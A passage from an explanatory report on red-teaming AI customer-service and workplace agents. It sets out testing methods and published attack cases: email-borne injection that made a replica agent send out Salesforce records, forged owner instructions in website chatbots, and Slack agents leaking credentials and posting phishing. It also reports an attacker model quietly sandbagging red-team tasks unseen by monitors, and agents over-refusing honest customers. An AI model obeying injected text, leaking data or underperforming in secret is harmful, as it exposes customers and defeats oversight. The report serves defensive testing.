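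The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, agrees with Rivers. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another firm supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover, a much larger risk than the C$812.02 Air Canada paid one customer, although the guidance reports no fine against a business that deployed a chatbot.

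Liability is a good reason to test any application whose answers customers act on. It is a weaker reason to test those applications first, because the company will also be responsible if an internal agent leaks customers' records.

### Failures become public

For *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (2024), Stanley and Lettie, of the US research organisation MITRE, searched a public database of AI incidents for chatbots and language models and kept the 52 incidents in which generated text had caused harm or could have. One of their ten risk categories, in which the chatbot makes a deal or commitment that the deployer did not intend, fits the one-dollar Tahoe. They found that the organisations behind the chatbots lost credibility in most or all of the incidents.

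This finding is partly circular, because the database collects news reports. A chatbot failure that no journalist heard of could not enter the database or hurt anyone's reputation. Internal failures are also less likely to reach the press, since the people who see them work for the company. Customer-facing failures would therefore dominate the public record even if internal ones were just as common.

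Embarrassment can still lead a company to take its chatbot offline. Fullpath shut down the chatbot on the Watsonville dealership's site, according to Futurism, and DPD and Aesthetify also switched theirs off, at least for a time. A company whose chatbot handles most of its enquiries could struggle to replace it at short notice.

Publicity is a poor measure of harm to customers. The story of DPD's chatbot being rude about the company spread around the world, but the customer's problem was that he could not find his parcel. Air Canada's chatbot politely gave a bereaved customer wrong information about refunds, which cost him several hundred dollars. A team that chose its tests by imagining headlines would look for swearing first and might never check whether the chatbot states the refund rules correctly.

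### Customer data and money

The chatbots in these incidents did harm through what they wrote, not by calling tools. The Watsonville chatbot could not sell a car, and DPD's could not look up a parcel. The risk to customers' data and money is a reason to prioritize only applications that can access them, such as the airline booking agent described earlier or an agent that issues refunds.

Attackers can repeat what works, which is a strong reason to test those applications first. A shop's refund agent might face 3,000 attempts, as many as the Watsonville chatbot did, and resist 99% of them. If the payment system caps each refund at 60 euros, the 30 successful attempts would cost the shop at most 1,800 euros. Without a cap, they would cost 30,000 euros if each attacker claimed a refund for a 1,000-euro laptop.

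A refund agent can also fail by refusing valid claims. The Competition and Markets Authority gives the example of an agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns period and turns down customers who are entitled to refunds. These errors save the shop money, so they won't appear as losses in its accounts, and a red team that looks only for undeserved refunds will miss them. Testers therefore have to pose as both fraudsters and honest customers with valid claims.

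### No employee checks each answer

A customer-facing application sends its answers without review by an employee who might catch a mistake. Air Canada's representative conceded its chatbot's error in February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot gave the answer, when a customer brought it to the airline's attention with a screenshot. Other customers may have got the same answer and accepted the airline's refusal to honor it.

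Of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot, most of them internal, 12 had a human in the loop, according to the AI Verify Foundation. This supports the idea that internal tools often have a human check. Such checks are much less common for internal agents that take actions as well as draft text. If an employee asks an agent to reset a password or post an announcement, the agent may do so before anyone reviews the action. It is useful to ask whether a person sees each application's output before it takes effect, which does not always depend on who the users are.

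### Outsiders can test it through the chat window

A chat window is convenient to test because the tester needs no access to source code or internal accounts and sees what a customer or attacker would see. Journalists could therefore examine New York City's business chatbot without asking the city.

Convenience can justify testing an application early, even though it doesn't make the application riskier. If a day in the chat window would show whether a support bot invents policies, the company may as well run that test while it waits for access to something more dangerous. But the result would not cover the whole application. The chat does not show what an agent did with its tools, and a tester's chat may never bring up an instruction planted in a supplier's email.

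### Internal agents may have wider permissions

The best counterexample to testing customer-facing systems first is a month-long red-team exercise against two live workplace agents in Slack, a messaging service for companies. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's 2026 poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes the exercise. One agent, Saturday, helped with IT and security questions, and the other, DevBot, helped developers. Such agents connect to email, video meetings, code repositories and internal documents.

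The main weakness was the agents' permissions. The agents acted through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and these accounts had more permissions than the employee making the request. An employee could therefore use an agent to do things that the company's systems would have blocked the employee from doing directly. This is the "confusable deputy" problem from the discussion of prompt injection, and here the deputy had access to an entire company's tools.

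Beede's team also found that, in Slack threads with several participants, an agent lost track of whose request it was handling and leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. One agent kept its access to the code-hosting service GitHub after someone had explicitly disconnected it. The testers used prompt injection to get an agent to reveal part of a service account's credentials. They also tricked an agent into posting a complete phishing message, a fake meant to steal logins, in a channel that all staff read. Employees would have had good reason to trust the message because it came from the company's own assistant.

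The test covered two agents for one month, which is too little to show how common such faults are, and the testers had inside access that most attackers lack. Even so, a stolen service account could do more damage than the Watsonville chatbot, because it could give an attacker access to the customer database, including records that a well-built support agent would refuse to show.

The severity of possible errors can also be a reason to test an internal tool first, even without an attacker. The AI Verify Foundation observes that a clinical application has less tolerance for error than a customer service chatbot. For example, a hospital might use a tool to summarise patients' notes for doctors. Only staff use it, and a doctor reads every summary, but if it leaves out an allergy, the doctor may have no reason to suspect an omission. A wrong answer about visiting hours on the hospital's website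 would matter far less.

### Ranking by exposure, permissions, severity and reversibility

Being customer-facing is only a rough proxy for risk, so scoring each application on the underlying risk factors gives a better testing order. The scheme below gives one to three points for each of four factors, with more points for more risk.

Exposure measures who can get text to the model, directly or indirectly. An application gets one point if only a few employees can, two if all staff can or if outsiders can through emails and documents, and three if anyone can type to it. For permissions, it gets one point if it can read public pages, two if it can access a single person's records, and three if it can access many people's data or company systems. Severity is the harm that a plausible failure would do. For reversibility, the application gets one point if the company can easily put things right,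 two if it can do so only partly or at a cost, and three if the harm is permanent. The one-dollar Tahoe would get one point for reversibility because, as Gizmodo noted, the chatbot did nothing that people couldn't undo.

| Application | Exposure | Permissions | Severity | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page chatbot | 3: anyone can type to it | 1: reads public help pages | 1: a customer acts on a wrong answer | 1: the company corrects it and compensates the customer | 6 |
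| Refund agent | 3: anyone with an order, real or faked | 2: sees one customer's orders and pays refunds | 2: repeated fraud, or valid claims refused | 2: the company recovers some of the money | 9 |
| Internal IT agent | 2: all staff, and outsiders through emails and tickets | 3: a service account that covers mail, code and logins | 3: a breach across the company | 3: nobody can recall leaked data | 11 |

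On these scores, the IT agent comes first, the refund agent second and the help-page chatbot last. Testing customer-facing systems first would put the IT agent last. Multiplying the points instead of adding them gives 3, 24 and 54, which widens the gaps but keeps the order. The scores are judgements, so a one-point gap is too small to justify ranking one system above another.

The order also depends on how the company has built each application. If the IT agent can open only the account of the employee who asks, reads nothing from outside and needs approval before it changes anything, its permissions score falls to 2. Exposure stays at 2 because all staff can still type to it. Severity and reversibility might fall to 1 each, since the likely failures are a wrong answer or a bad proposal that the approver can refuse. The total is then 6, and the refund agent should be tested first, as it would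 be under the simple rule. If the help-page chatbot belongs to a pharmacy and answers questions about doses, it still reads only public pages, but severity and reversibility both rise to 3. Its total rises to 10, so its test should no longer wait until after the refund agent's. The simple rule doesn't distinguish between the two help-page chatbots, because both are customer-facing.

The permissions column is the easiest to fill in because it requires no attacks, only a list of the accounts and tools each application uses. The company should check that list against what the application can actually do. In Beede's test, someone believed they had already switched off the GitHub connection.

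## How is a red-team test of a customer service agent carried out?

Parloa, which makes voice and chat agents for customer service, published its testing method in June 2026. *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (Deutsch, 2026) describes a test from choosing the scope to the final retest. Parloa developed the method while working for one customer and has since made it repeatable for others. This is a vendor's account, and it describes how Parloa organises a test but doesn't report how often its agents fail. The airline's booking agent can serve as the worked example.

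### Scope, risks and hard invariants

Parloa tests how an agent behaves in conversation, including its system prompt, its use of tools, its content filters and its decisions to transfer a customer to a human. It leaves out penetration testing of the infrastructure, network attacks and attacks on the underlying platform. A typical test takes a few weeks. Human testers work in a preview console, and the final report recommends whether to approve the agent for deployment. Both facts suggest that the target is usually a copy that customers cannot use.

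This scope leaves time for many conversations, but it would miss some of the faults described earlier. Nobody would check whether the agent's service account has too many permissions. Parloa's list of security attacks covers text that a customer types, including fake tool results, but not text that an outsider plants in a page the agent retrieves. An airline whose agent searches a customer forum would have to test separately for planted text.

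Parloa sorts the risks into five categories, which the table applies to the booking agent.

| Category | What a simulated customer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and harm | A stranded passenger hints that she may hurt herself | Transfer her to a human |
| Security | A man who has not proved his identity claims to be a supervisor and asks for a passenger's itinerary | Refuse until he passes the identity check |
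| Reliability and accuracy | A customer insists that an employee promised her a free change yesterday | Politely state the fare rule it has retrieved |
| Bias and fairness | Two customers with names that suggest different ethnic origins ask for the same refund | Treat both the same |
| Business and brand | A customer invites the agent to agree that a rival airline is run by crooks | Decline and return to the booking |

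A bias test needs pairs of conversations that differ only in a detail that implies something about the customer, such as a name, because a single conversation cannot reveal unequal treatment. The agent's replies also vary by chance, so the airline would need many pairs before it could attribute a difference to the names. Accuracy tests include tool faults. If the booking system returns nothing, the agent should say so rather than invent a departure time.

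For actions that involve money, identity or sensitive data, Parloa sets hard invariants, which are rules that the agent must never break. A typical set has four, which would look like this for the airline:

- The agent discloses nothing about a booking until the customer has passed the identity check.
- It changes a booking only after it has confirmed the customer's identity, the ticket's eligibility and the details of the change, and the customer has explicitly agreed.
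- After a fixed number of failed identity checks, it stops and follows the escalation procedure.
- It never reveals a full card number or the raw output of a tool.

Any breach is a critical finding, whatever led to it. An agent that shows a stranger someone else's itinerary fails the test, even if the stranger told a very convincing story.

### Scenarios and simulated customers

Parloa keeps a catalogue of attack scenarios. Each has a briefing, which describes a customer's character and strategy, and a table of variables. A briefing for the airline might describe a customer with a non-changeable ticket who claims that an employee has already approved a change. The variables could be the route, the customer's tone and the reason for the change. A language model plays the customer and holds one conversation for each row of the table. A typical test uses 30 to 40 scenarios and produces 1,000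 to 1,500 or more conversations, about 25 to 50 per scenario.

Parloa's staff write some scenarios by hand to test a particular safeguard, such as the identity check. Software generates others from a large set of real attack conversations. In the generated scenarios, the simulated customer has instructions for each phase of the attack but can adapt to the agent's replies.

Testers have to decide how much the simulated customer knows about the company's policy. The attacking programs that Nakash and colleagues used against their simulated airline could read the airline's policy. A program could work out, for example, that falsely claiming to have bought insurance might get an ineligible ticket cancelled. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hid the policy from the attackers of its simulated retail support agent, so they had to find the policy's limits by talking to the agent.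 An airline publishes many of its fare rules, which makes the informed attacker realistic, but only staff would know its internal rules on waivers. The airline could reasonably test with both informed and uninformed attackers.

The conversation before an attack can also affect whether the attack succeeds. In one version of their test, Hashemi Rad and colleagues had the simulated customer complete an honest, unrelated request before the attack, such as naming someone to collect an order. The average failure rate across six models rose from 39% to 56%. Testers would miss this effect if every conversation in their catalogue opened with the attack.

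Simulated customers also make mistakes that can spoil a test. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that volunteers its phone number before the agent has asked for it. In a test of the airline's identity check, testers then couldn't tell whether the agent would have asked. Some simulated customers refuse to attack, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues discarded those conversations as simulator errors. Counting them as attacks that the agent had resisted would make the agent look safer than it is.

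### The coverage grid

A thousand conversations can still miss an important combination of circumstances. Parloa therefore maps its scenarios onto a grid whose dimensions usually include how the identity check went, what state the account is in and what the customer wants to do. A grid for the booking agent could have these values:

- Three identity outcomes: the customer passes the check, gives details that don't match, or tries to skip it.
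- Four booking states: changeable, non-changeable, cancelled by the airline, or already flown.
- Five actions: see the itinerary, change the date, cancel for a refund, change the contact email, or add a bag.

These make 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 cells, and running 20 conversations in each gives 1,200 conversations. In 40 of the cells, the customer has not passed the identity check, so the agent should carry out none of the actions. In the other 20, the agent should agree to some requests, such as a new date for a changeable ticket, and decline others.

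The grid helps the airline locate a fault. Suppose the agent fails in 12 of the 1,200 conversations, or 1%. If all 12 failures occur when a customer skips the identity check and asks to see an itinerary, they come from four cells with 80 conversations in total, where the failure rate is 15%. The airline then knows that its look-up tool can run before the identity check. Failures scattered over the grid would point to a more general weakness, perhaps in the model.

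Each cell gets only 20 conversations, so finding no failures is weak evidence that the cell is safe. The grid would also use up a typical test, leaving no conversations for hate speech or bias. The airline could run fewer conversations where a failure would do little harm. Cutting the 12 cells about adding a bag from 20 conversations to five each would free 180. A grid also covers only the circumstances its makers thought of. This one has no cell for a divorced couple who share a booking, although one of them may want to find out where the other is flying.

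### Scoring by rules and by LLM judges

Parloa logs each conversation, including every tool call, and marks it as a pass or a fail, using rules where possible. For example, the agent fails if the log shows that it looked up a booking before the identity check succeeded, whatever it told the customer. Other rules search the agent's replies for unmasked card numbers or check whether it escalated after too many attempts.

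Rules can also compare the final state of a database with the state a correct agent would have left. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did this for their retail agent, requiring the refund destination to match exactly. A language model decided whether two texts meant the same thing when only the wording of a free-text field differed, such as the reason on a support ticket.

Rules that search for suspicious words are much less reliable. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. *Agentic Security* estimates that the simple pattern-matchers included with most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies.

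Parloa uses an LLM judge for questions of meaning, such as whether the agent accepted a customer's false claim about the fare rules. The judge applies a written standard and explains its verdict. Using LLM judges is common. In Singapore's pilot, according to the AI Verify Foundation, testers used them for 14 of the 17 applications, human reviewers for 13 and rules for 10.

An LLM judge that is usually right can still badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose the booking agent fails in 20 of 1,200 conversations. The judge catches 90% of these failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations.

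| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| The agent did nothing wrong | 59 | 1,121 | 1,180 |
| Total | 77 | 1,123 | 1,200 |

The judge flags 6.4% of conversations as failures, almost four times the true rate of 1.7%, and fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct. Its verdicts still match the truth in 95% of conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would match in 98%, so when failures are rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence of a judge's quality. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports the same problem when nearly every case is a failure.

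If the airline knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old formula from statistics. For failure rates it reads

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.064 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.6%. With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

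The airline can learn the judge's error rates only by having people label some conversations and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. It needs many labels. If reviewers label 50 conversations as sound and the judge flagged four of them, the estimated false alarm rate is 8%. Even if the true rate is 5%, about one such sample in four would contain four or more false alarms. Putting 8% into the formula gives a failure rate of minus 1.9%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of its four corrected rates for one film catalogue also fell below zero, because they rested on only three labels of one kind.

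When failures are rare, having people read every conversation the judge flagged is simpler. In the example, they would read 77 conversations and confirm 18 failures. They would not find the two failures the judge missed, and a random sample of 200 from the 1,123 passed conversations would probably contain neither. Testers can measure how often the judge misses failures by giving it conversations they know to be failures. Reviewers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that anyone who treats human labels as the truth is measuring how often the judge agrees with the reviewers.

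LLM judges can raise many false alarms. MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, used LLM judges to check its tools, partly on conversations from the live product. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second judge did not confirm 94% of them. The company then tightened the definition of a failure, chose a judge model for each type of check and, for many types, required several runs of the same judge to agree. On 2,482 invented cases, the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the company had written to test them, but these were deliberately obvious, so the result does not show how many subtle failures the judges now miss.

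Requiring agreement suits MagicSchool because its analysts have little time and want only clear cases. A red team looking for rare and serious failures loses more by missing one. If a judge catches 90% of failures in each run and its errors are independent, three runs that must all agree will catch only 73%. In the airline example, they would miss about five real failures instead of two. The red team can instead send each flag to a second judge that does not know the first one's verdict, as *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes, and then to a person.

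### Refusing honest customers

An agent that refuses everything would pass nearly every attack scenario in the catalogue. A red team therefore also has to test for over-refusal, which means turning down legitimate requests, and count it as a failure.

Parloa's account doesn't describe a test for guardrails that wrongly block honest customers, and one of its scoring rules could hide such errors. If a guardrail replaces the agent's answer with a fixed refusal, Parloa tells the LLM judge to pass the conversation, because the agent didn't write the refusal. That makes sense when the customer is an attacker, but if the same rule applied to an honest customer whose question was wrongly blocked, the test would record a success.

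*TACT-Bench* pairs every attack with at least one similar request from an honest customer. For example, an attacker tries to get a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. In a separate conversation, an honest customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account. The agent earns credit for refusing the attack in proportion to the share of matching honest requests it completes. An agent that refuses 90% of attacks but completes half of the matching honest requests would score about 45%.

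In some of the attack conversations, the attacker asks for something the policy allows once it has run out of tactics. The agent fails if it refuses this request, so the failure rates in *TACT-Bench* include some conversations in which the agent resisted the attack.

According to the AI Verify Foundation, Changi Airport measured over-refusal in its AskMax chatbot as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. Whether it should have answered depended on its remit and the documents it had retrieved. The airline could do something similar in its grid by making half the customers honest in each cell where the agent is allowed to act.

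### Automated and human testers

After the automated conversations, an expert at Parloa attacks the agent by hand, concentrating on areas where those conversations revealed weaknesses. Deutsch expects people to be better at unusual approaches and at manipulation that builds up over several messages. New attacks found this way go into the catalogue.

Until recently, most researchers would have said that people are better attackers than automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described human attackers as often the most effective, because they adapt using creativity and knowledge of the field. NIST analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents in test scenarios, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models.

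In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. In one test, GPT-Red planted instructions in material that an agent running on GPT-5.1 would read. It succeeded in 84% of simulated scenarios it had not seen in training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The Decoder reports that in another test GPT-Red manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

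The result has limits for customer service. OpenAI acknowledges that human testers are still needed to try attacks spread over several messages, and a dishonest customer can usually send several messages. OpenAI also does not plan to release GPT-Red, so an airline has to use weaker tools.

Automated attackers succeed more often when they can revise their attempts. On the simulation platform *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacking program succeeded against agents that manage customer records in about 37% of cases on its first attempt, over 85% after three rounds of revision, and nearly all after ten. A test that tries each attack only once would make the same agents look much safer.

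*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) used the same platform, with simulated agents for telecoms, customer records, office workflows and coding. After an attack failed, one model explained why and another wrote the next attempt. The study compared three ways of dividing this work between models.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
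|---|---|---|
| A separate critic | A separate attacker | 57.3% |
| The target agent | A separate attacker | 63.2% |
| The target agent | The target agent | 46.2% |

The target agent is a good critic because it still has the whole episode in its context, including its instructions, the tool results and its own reasoning. An outside critic may see only that the booking did not change, in which case it cannot tell whether the agent recognised the trick, never opened the planted text or hit a tool error. Each of these calls for a different next attempt. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its context, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

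The target agent is bad at writing attacks on itself, partly because it refuses. It refused in 48% of tasks when it had to write the next attack, and in 14% when a separate attacker wrote it. In one set-up, refusals were rare but the attacks were still much weaker. The arrangement that works best overall does not work best for every kind of attack. When the attacker planted text to obtain improper refunds from the telecoms agent, asking the target for criticism lowered the success rate in all three set-ups. That category has only about twenty tasks, so the reversal could be due to chance.

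An airline could use this arrangement on a staging copy, where it can pause the agent and question it. An outsider at the chat window would see only the agent's replies. The airline would also have to check that its attacking model is not holding back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a lack of effort by the attacking model rather than the safety of the agent.

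Many companies will start with a free tool such as PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red-teaming. It can send attacks over many messages, adapt them and score the replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tested PyRIT on models in an isolated environment, not on live agents. It found that PyRIT scores only what the model writes and cannot observe which tools an agent called or what changed as a result. If the booking agent told an attacker "I can't change that ticket" but changed it anyway, PyRIT on its own would record a successful defence. The alliance estimates PyRIT's support for testing a whole agent at 40%, compared with 80% for testing how an agent responds to prompts.

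PyRIT also needs an expert to choose the objectives, keep the attacks up to date and interpret the results. The expert also has to find a model that will write attacks, since many refuse. Microsoft sells a more automated service built on PyRIT, which does examine tool outputs. Its tests for leaked data and prohibited actions work only in English and send only one message, and the service does not support agents built outside Microsoft's Foundry platform.

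Human testing is expensive but not prohibitively so. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours attacking a simulated banking agent, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model, so each attempt cost about $7 and each successful attack about $52. At the same price per attempt, having people hold all 1,200 of the airline's conversations would cost about $8,300, although a long conversation with a support agent would probably take longer than one of these attacks. Repeating this after every software update would soon become impractical.

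*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that people and programs receive. People can turn a description of the situation into a plan of attack, while programs need detailed instructions but can test any interface. The airline could therefore use programs to fill the grid and ask a few experienced reservation staff what a dishonest customer would try. Staff who have handled divorced couples on the phone might think of the cell missing from the grid.

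### Severity and repair

Parloa's report to the deployer lists each finding with its severity, the conversations that prove it, its likely cause and a proposed fix. It also recommends whether to approve the agent, approve it with conditions or reject it. The table gives Parloa's four grades with examples for the airline.

| Grade | Parloa's definition | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
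| Critical | Immediate security, safety or regulatory risk | It shows an itinerary before the identity check |
| High | Significant weakness that affects the brand or compliance | A false notice typed by a customer makes it ignore its instructions |
| Medium | Problem of quality or reliability | It invents a baggage allowance |
| Low | Inconsistency or room for improvement | It answers an unusual question clumsily |

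The grades depend largely on the type of failure, which can understate the harm. Parloa lists hallucination as medium, so inventing a refund rule would get the same grade as a harmless mistake about the in-flight menu, even though a false statement about refunds brought Air Canada before a tribunal. An airline would do better to grade each failure by how much it could harm a customer, as NCS did for its career chatbot. This would also account for the harm of over-refusal, since refusing a valid cancellation an hour before the deadline can cost a passenger the whole fare.

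Deutsch lists several kinds of repair. Suppose a customer persuades the agent to move a non-changeable ticket by typing a fake airline notice. The airline could add a warning to the system prompt, have a guardrail block messages that resemble official notices, or switch to a model that is harder to fool. It could also modify the tool so that the booking system rejects any change the fare does not allow.

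The change to the tool is the only fix for injection failures that works whatever the customer types. A stronger prompt may make them rarer, and Deutsch writes that it can close many of them. However, software can enforce only what it can check. It can read the fare type in the booking record, but it cannot tell whether a customer who asks for a bereavement fare has really lost a relative.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared two safeguards on their simulated retail agent. One used fixed rules to check each tool call before it ran. The other used a language model that read the whole conversation and a checklist. Without either safeguard, the six models tested failed in 39% of attacks on average. The rules reduced that to 31% and the language-model check to 30%, so neither came close to solving the problem. The rules were better for honest customers. On the score that also counts honest requests,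 they gained 8.6 points and improved every model, while the language-model check gained only 2.0 points and made two of the six slightly worse.

### The retest and the regression suite

After the deployer has made its repairs, Parloa runs the same attacks again and reports which failures are gone and whether new ones have appeared. Using the same attacks makes the two results comparable, but if the airline has only blocked the phrases from the first test, the agent will pass the retest and still fail when a customer words the false notice differently. The retest should therefore also include new versions of each successful attack.

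It should also include honest requests, because a repair can make an agent refuse them, as City Developments found with its chatbot.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often draw conclusions from attack success rates that are not comparable. A before-and-after comparison is sound only if the airline keeps everything except the agent the same, including the simulated customers, the number of attempts per attack and the judge. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool AI's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate. If the airline's judge changed between the two tests, the airline could wrongly credit or blame its repair for a difference caused by the judge.

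Failure counts can also change by chance. If the booking agent fails in 20 of 1,200 conversations before the repair and 12 of 1,200 afterwards, the repair may have done nothing. With no real change, a difference at least that large would appear in roughly one comparison out of five. Breaking the results down by the grid helps distinguish a real improvement from chance. If the 80 conversations about skipping the identity check produced 12 failures before the repair and none afterwards, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

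The deployer then reuses the scenarios as a regression suite, a set of tests repeated to catch old failures that have returned. Deutsch recommends running it after every change to the prompt, the model or the tools. Such a suite might have alerted DPD to the problem before its chatbot began to swear, since the company blamed an update made the previous day. The suite complements monitoring of real conversations after launch.

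A regression suite becomes less useful as it ages. If an old attack stops working after a model upgrade, the upgrade may have removed the weakness, or the new model may just react differently to that wording. The catalogue should therefore record why each attack worked as well as its wording. For the false notice, testers would note that the agent accepted a claim of authority without checking it. They can then write a new attack on the same weakness to check whether the upgrade removed it.

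## What have tests of customer support agents found?

Tests of customer support agents have repeatedly found five weaknesses. The agent does not identify who is writing to it. It acts with its own permissions rather than the customer's. Nothing checks what passes between the model and its tools. The agent treats text that outsiders have put in its knowledge base as trustworthy. It also promises customers things that policy does not allow. Most published tests used simulations or replicas with invented data, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often real customers are affected.

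### The agent does not know who is writing

A customer who phones a bank to replace a lost card has to show that the card is hers. Sometimes only a rule in the agent's system prompt enforces this. The agent looks up the account, compares the caller's answers with the record, and must not disclose the record until the answers match. It therefore has access to the private data before it has verified the caller.

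*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with eleven voice agents and 3,300 simulated calls to a fictional bank. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who failed the check, but they often told those callers which detail was wrong, which makes the details much easier to guess. If two details have 20 plausible values each, an impostor who hears only yes or no may need up to 400 attempts, while one who learns which detail was wrong needs at most 40.

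In a second simulation, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) moved the identity check from the prompt into the tools. Callers to an electricity company's billing line give an account number, a name and one more detail. A verification tool reports only whether everything matches and how many attempts remain. No account tool works until the check succeeds, and three failures lock the check. Across fourteen voice systems, the agents followed the identity rule on 99.0% of calls. On the other calls, the tools still would not have supplied a record before the check succeeded, but an agent could have made something up.

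The 99.0% doesn't measure good service, because an agent that never verifies anyone also keeps to the rule. The agents made the right account changes on only 54.8% of calls. The two simulations differ in their tasks, tools and agents, so comparing them doesn't show how much the new design helped. Both come from Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform.

In *KC-Bench* (2026), simulated retail agents often failed to notice that the identity a customer gave conflicted with the shop's records. They did no better with one simple delivery question than with three complicated returns, so overload is an unlikely cause. *KC-Bench* recommends that production systems check identity and permissions in the tools instead of relying on the model.

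An agent can also mistake a visitor for the company. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that small organisations use to add an AI chatbot to their websites. The plugins appeared on 10,417 public sites in a web archive from August 2024. Eight of them, used by about 8,000 sites, let the visitor's browser send back the conversation history with each new message and did not check whether the visitor had changed it, so a visitor could insert replies the chatbot had never given. Seven of the eight also let visitors insert instructions that seemed to come from the site's owner.

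Model makers train their models to put the owner's instructions above the visitor's, so forging an instruction from the owner is especially effective. The researchers tested such forgeries on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, and a request backed by a forged instruction from the owner worked on 56%. They also built a local simulation of a water-bottle shop's chatbot with a loosely worded system prompt, and tried to make it write computer code at the shop's expense. Five OpenAI models never complied when the attack came as an ordinary message, but complied in 98% of attempts when it seemed to come from the owner.

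Developers can fix the flaw with ordinary web engineering, either by keeping the conversation on the server or by having the server sign each message so that it can detect any change. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the eight developers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its own servers, a fix that covers about half of the affected sites. Another developer replied that some uses of its plugin depend on editing messages. The developer added a warning to its logs but left the flaw in place.

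Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, have exposed similar problems in deployed agents. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes work that earned over $50,000 in a few weekends, largely for flaws in the identity checks around the agent.

### The agent acts with its own permissions

When a customer logs in to a shop's website, the order page shows only her orders, because the software adds her customer number to every database request. A support agent may instead connect through an account that can read everyone's orders, so only the model's behaviour prevents it from showing one customer's data to another. The workplace agents in Slack described earlier had this fault too.

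The best-known demonstration in customer service comes from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity tested a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without programming. Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent on YouTube as a model of what the platform could do, and *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) names it as the inspiration for the test. The agent reads incoming requests, looks up missing details in customer databases, and forwards each request to the right representative.

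Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the replica as a slimmed-down version with three connections:

- an inbox in which an email from anyone would start the agent
- a knowledge file of about ten rows, which listed the support staff responsible for each account
- Salesforce, a system in which companies keep customer records.

Zenity's researchers sent the agent emails containing injections. The agent first disclosed the names of its knowledge sources and tools. It then emailed the researchers the whole knowledge file, and finally dozens of complete customer records, as many as one email could hold. Nobody at the company using the agent had to click on anything. Zenity Labs calls this exfiltrating the entire customer database, although the email it describes contained only dozens of records.

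*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the researchers connected their replica of McKinsey's agent to a Salesforce test environment, so the test exposed no real customer data. The test also does not prove that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked data, since it may have had protections that the public video did not show.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. The injections from the test no longer work. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognises malicious messages. It warned that malicious messages worded differently would still get through.

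Zenity has an interest in that conclusion, because it sells protection for Copilot Studio. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the findings sobering but expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, many of which it considers overhyped. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter by a Zenity co-founder, states that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, and Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that all of these are wide open to similar injections. That estimate of the number at risk deserves particular caution, because finding an agent online does not show that it can read customer records or would reveal them.

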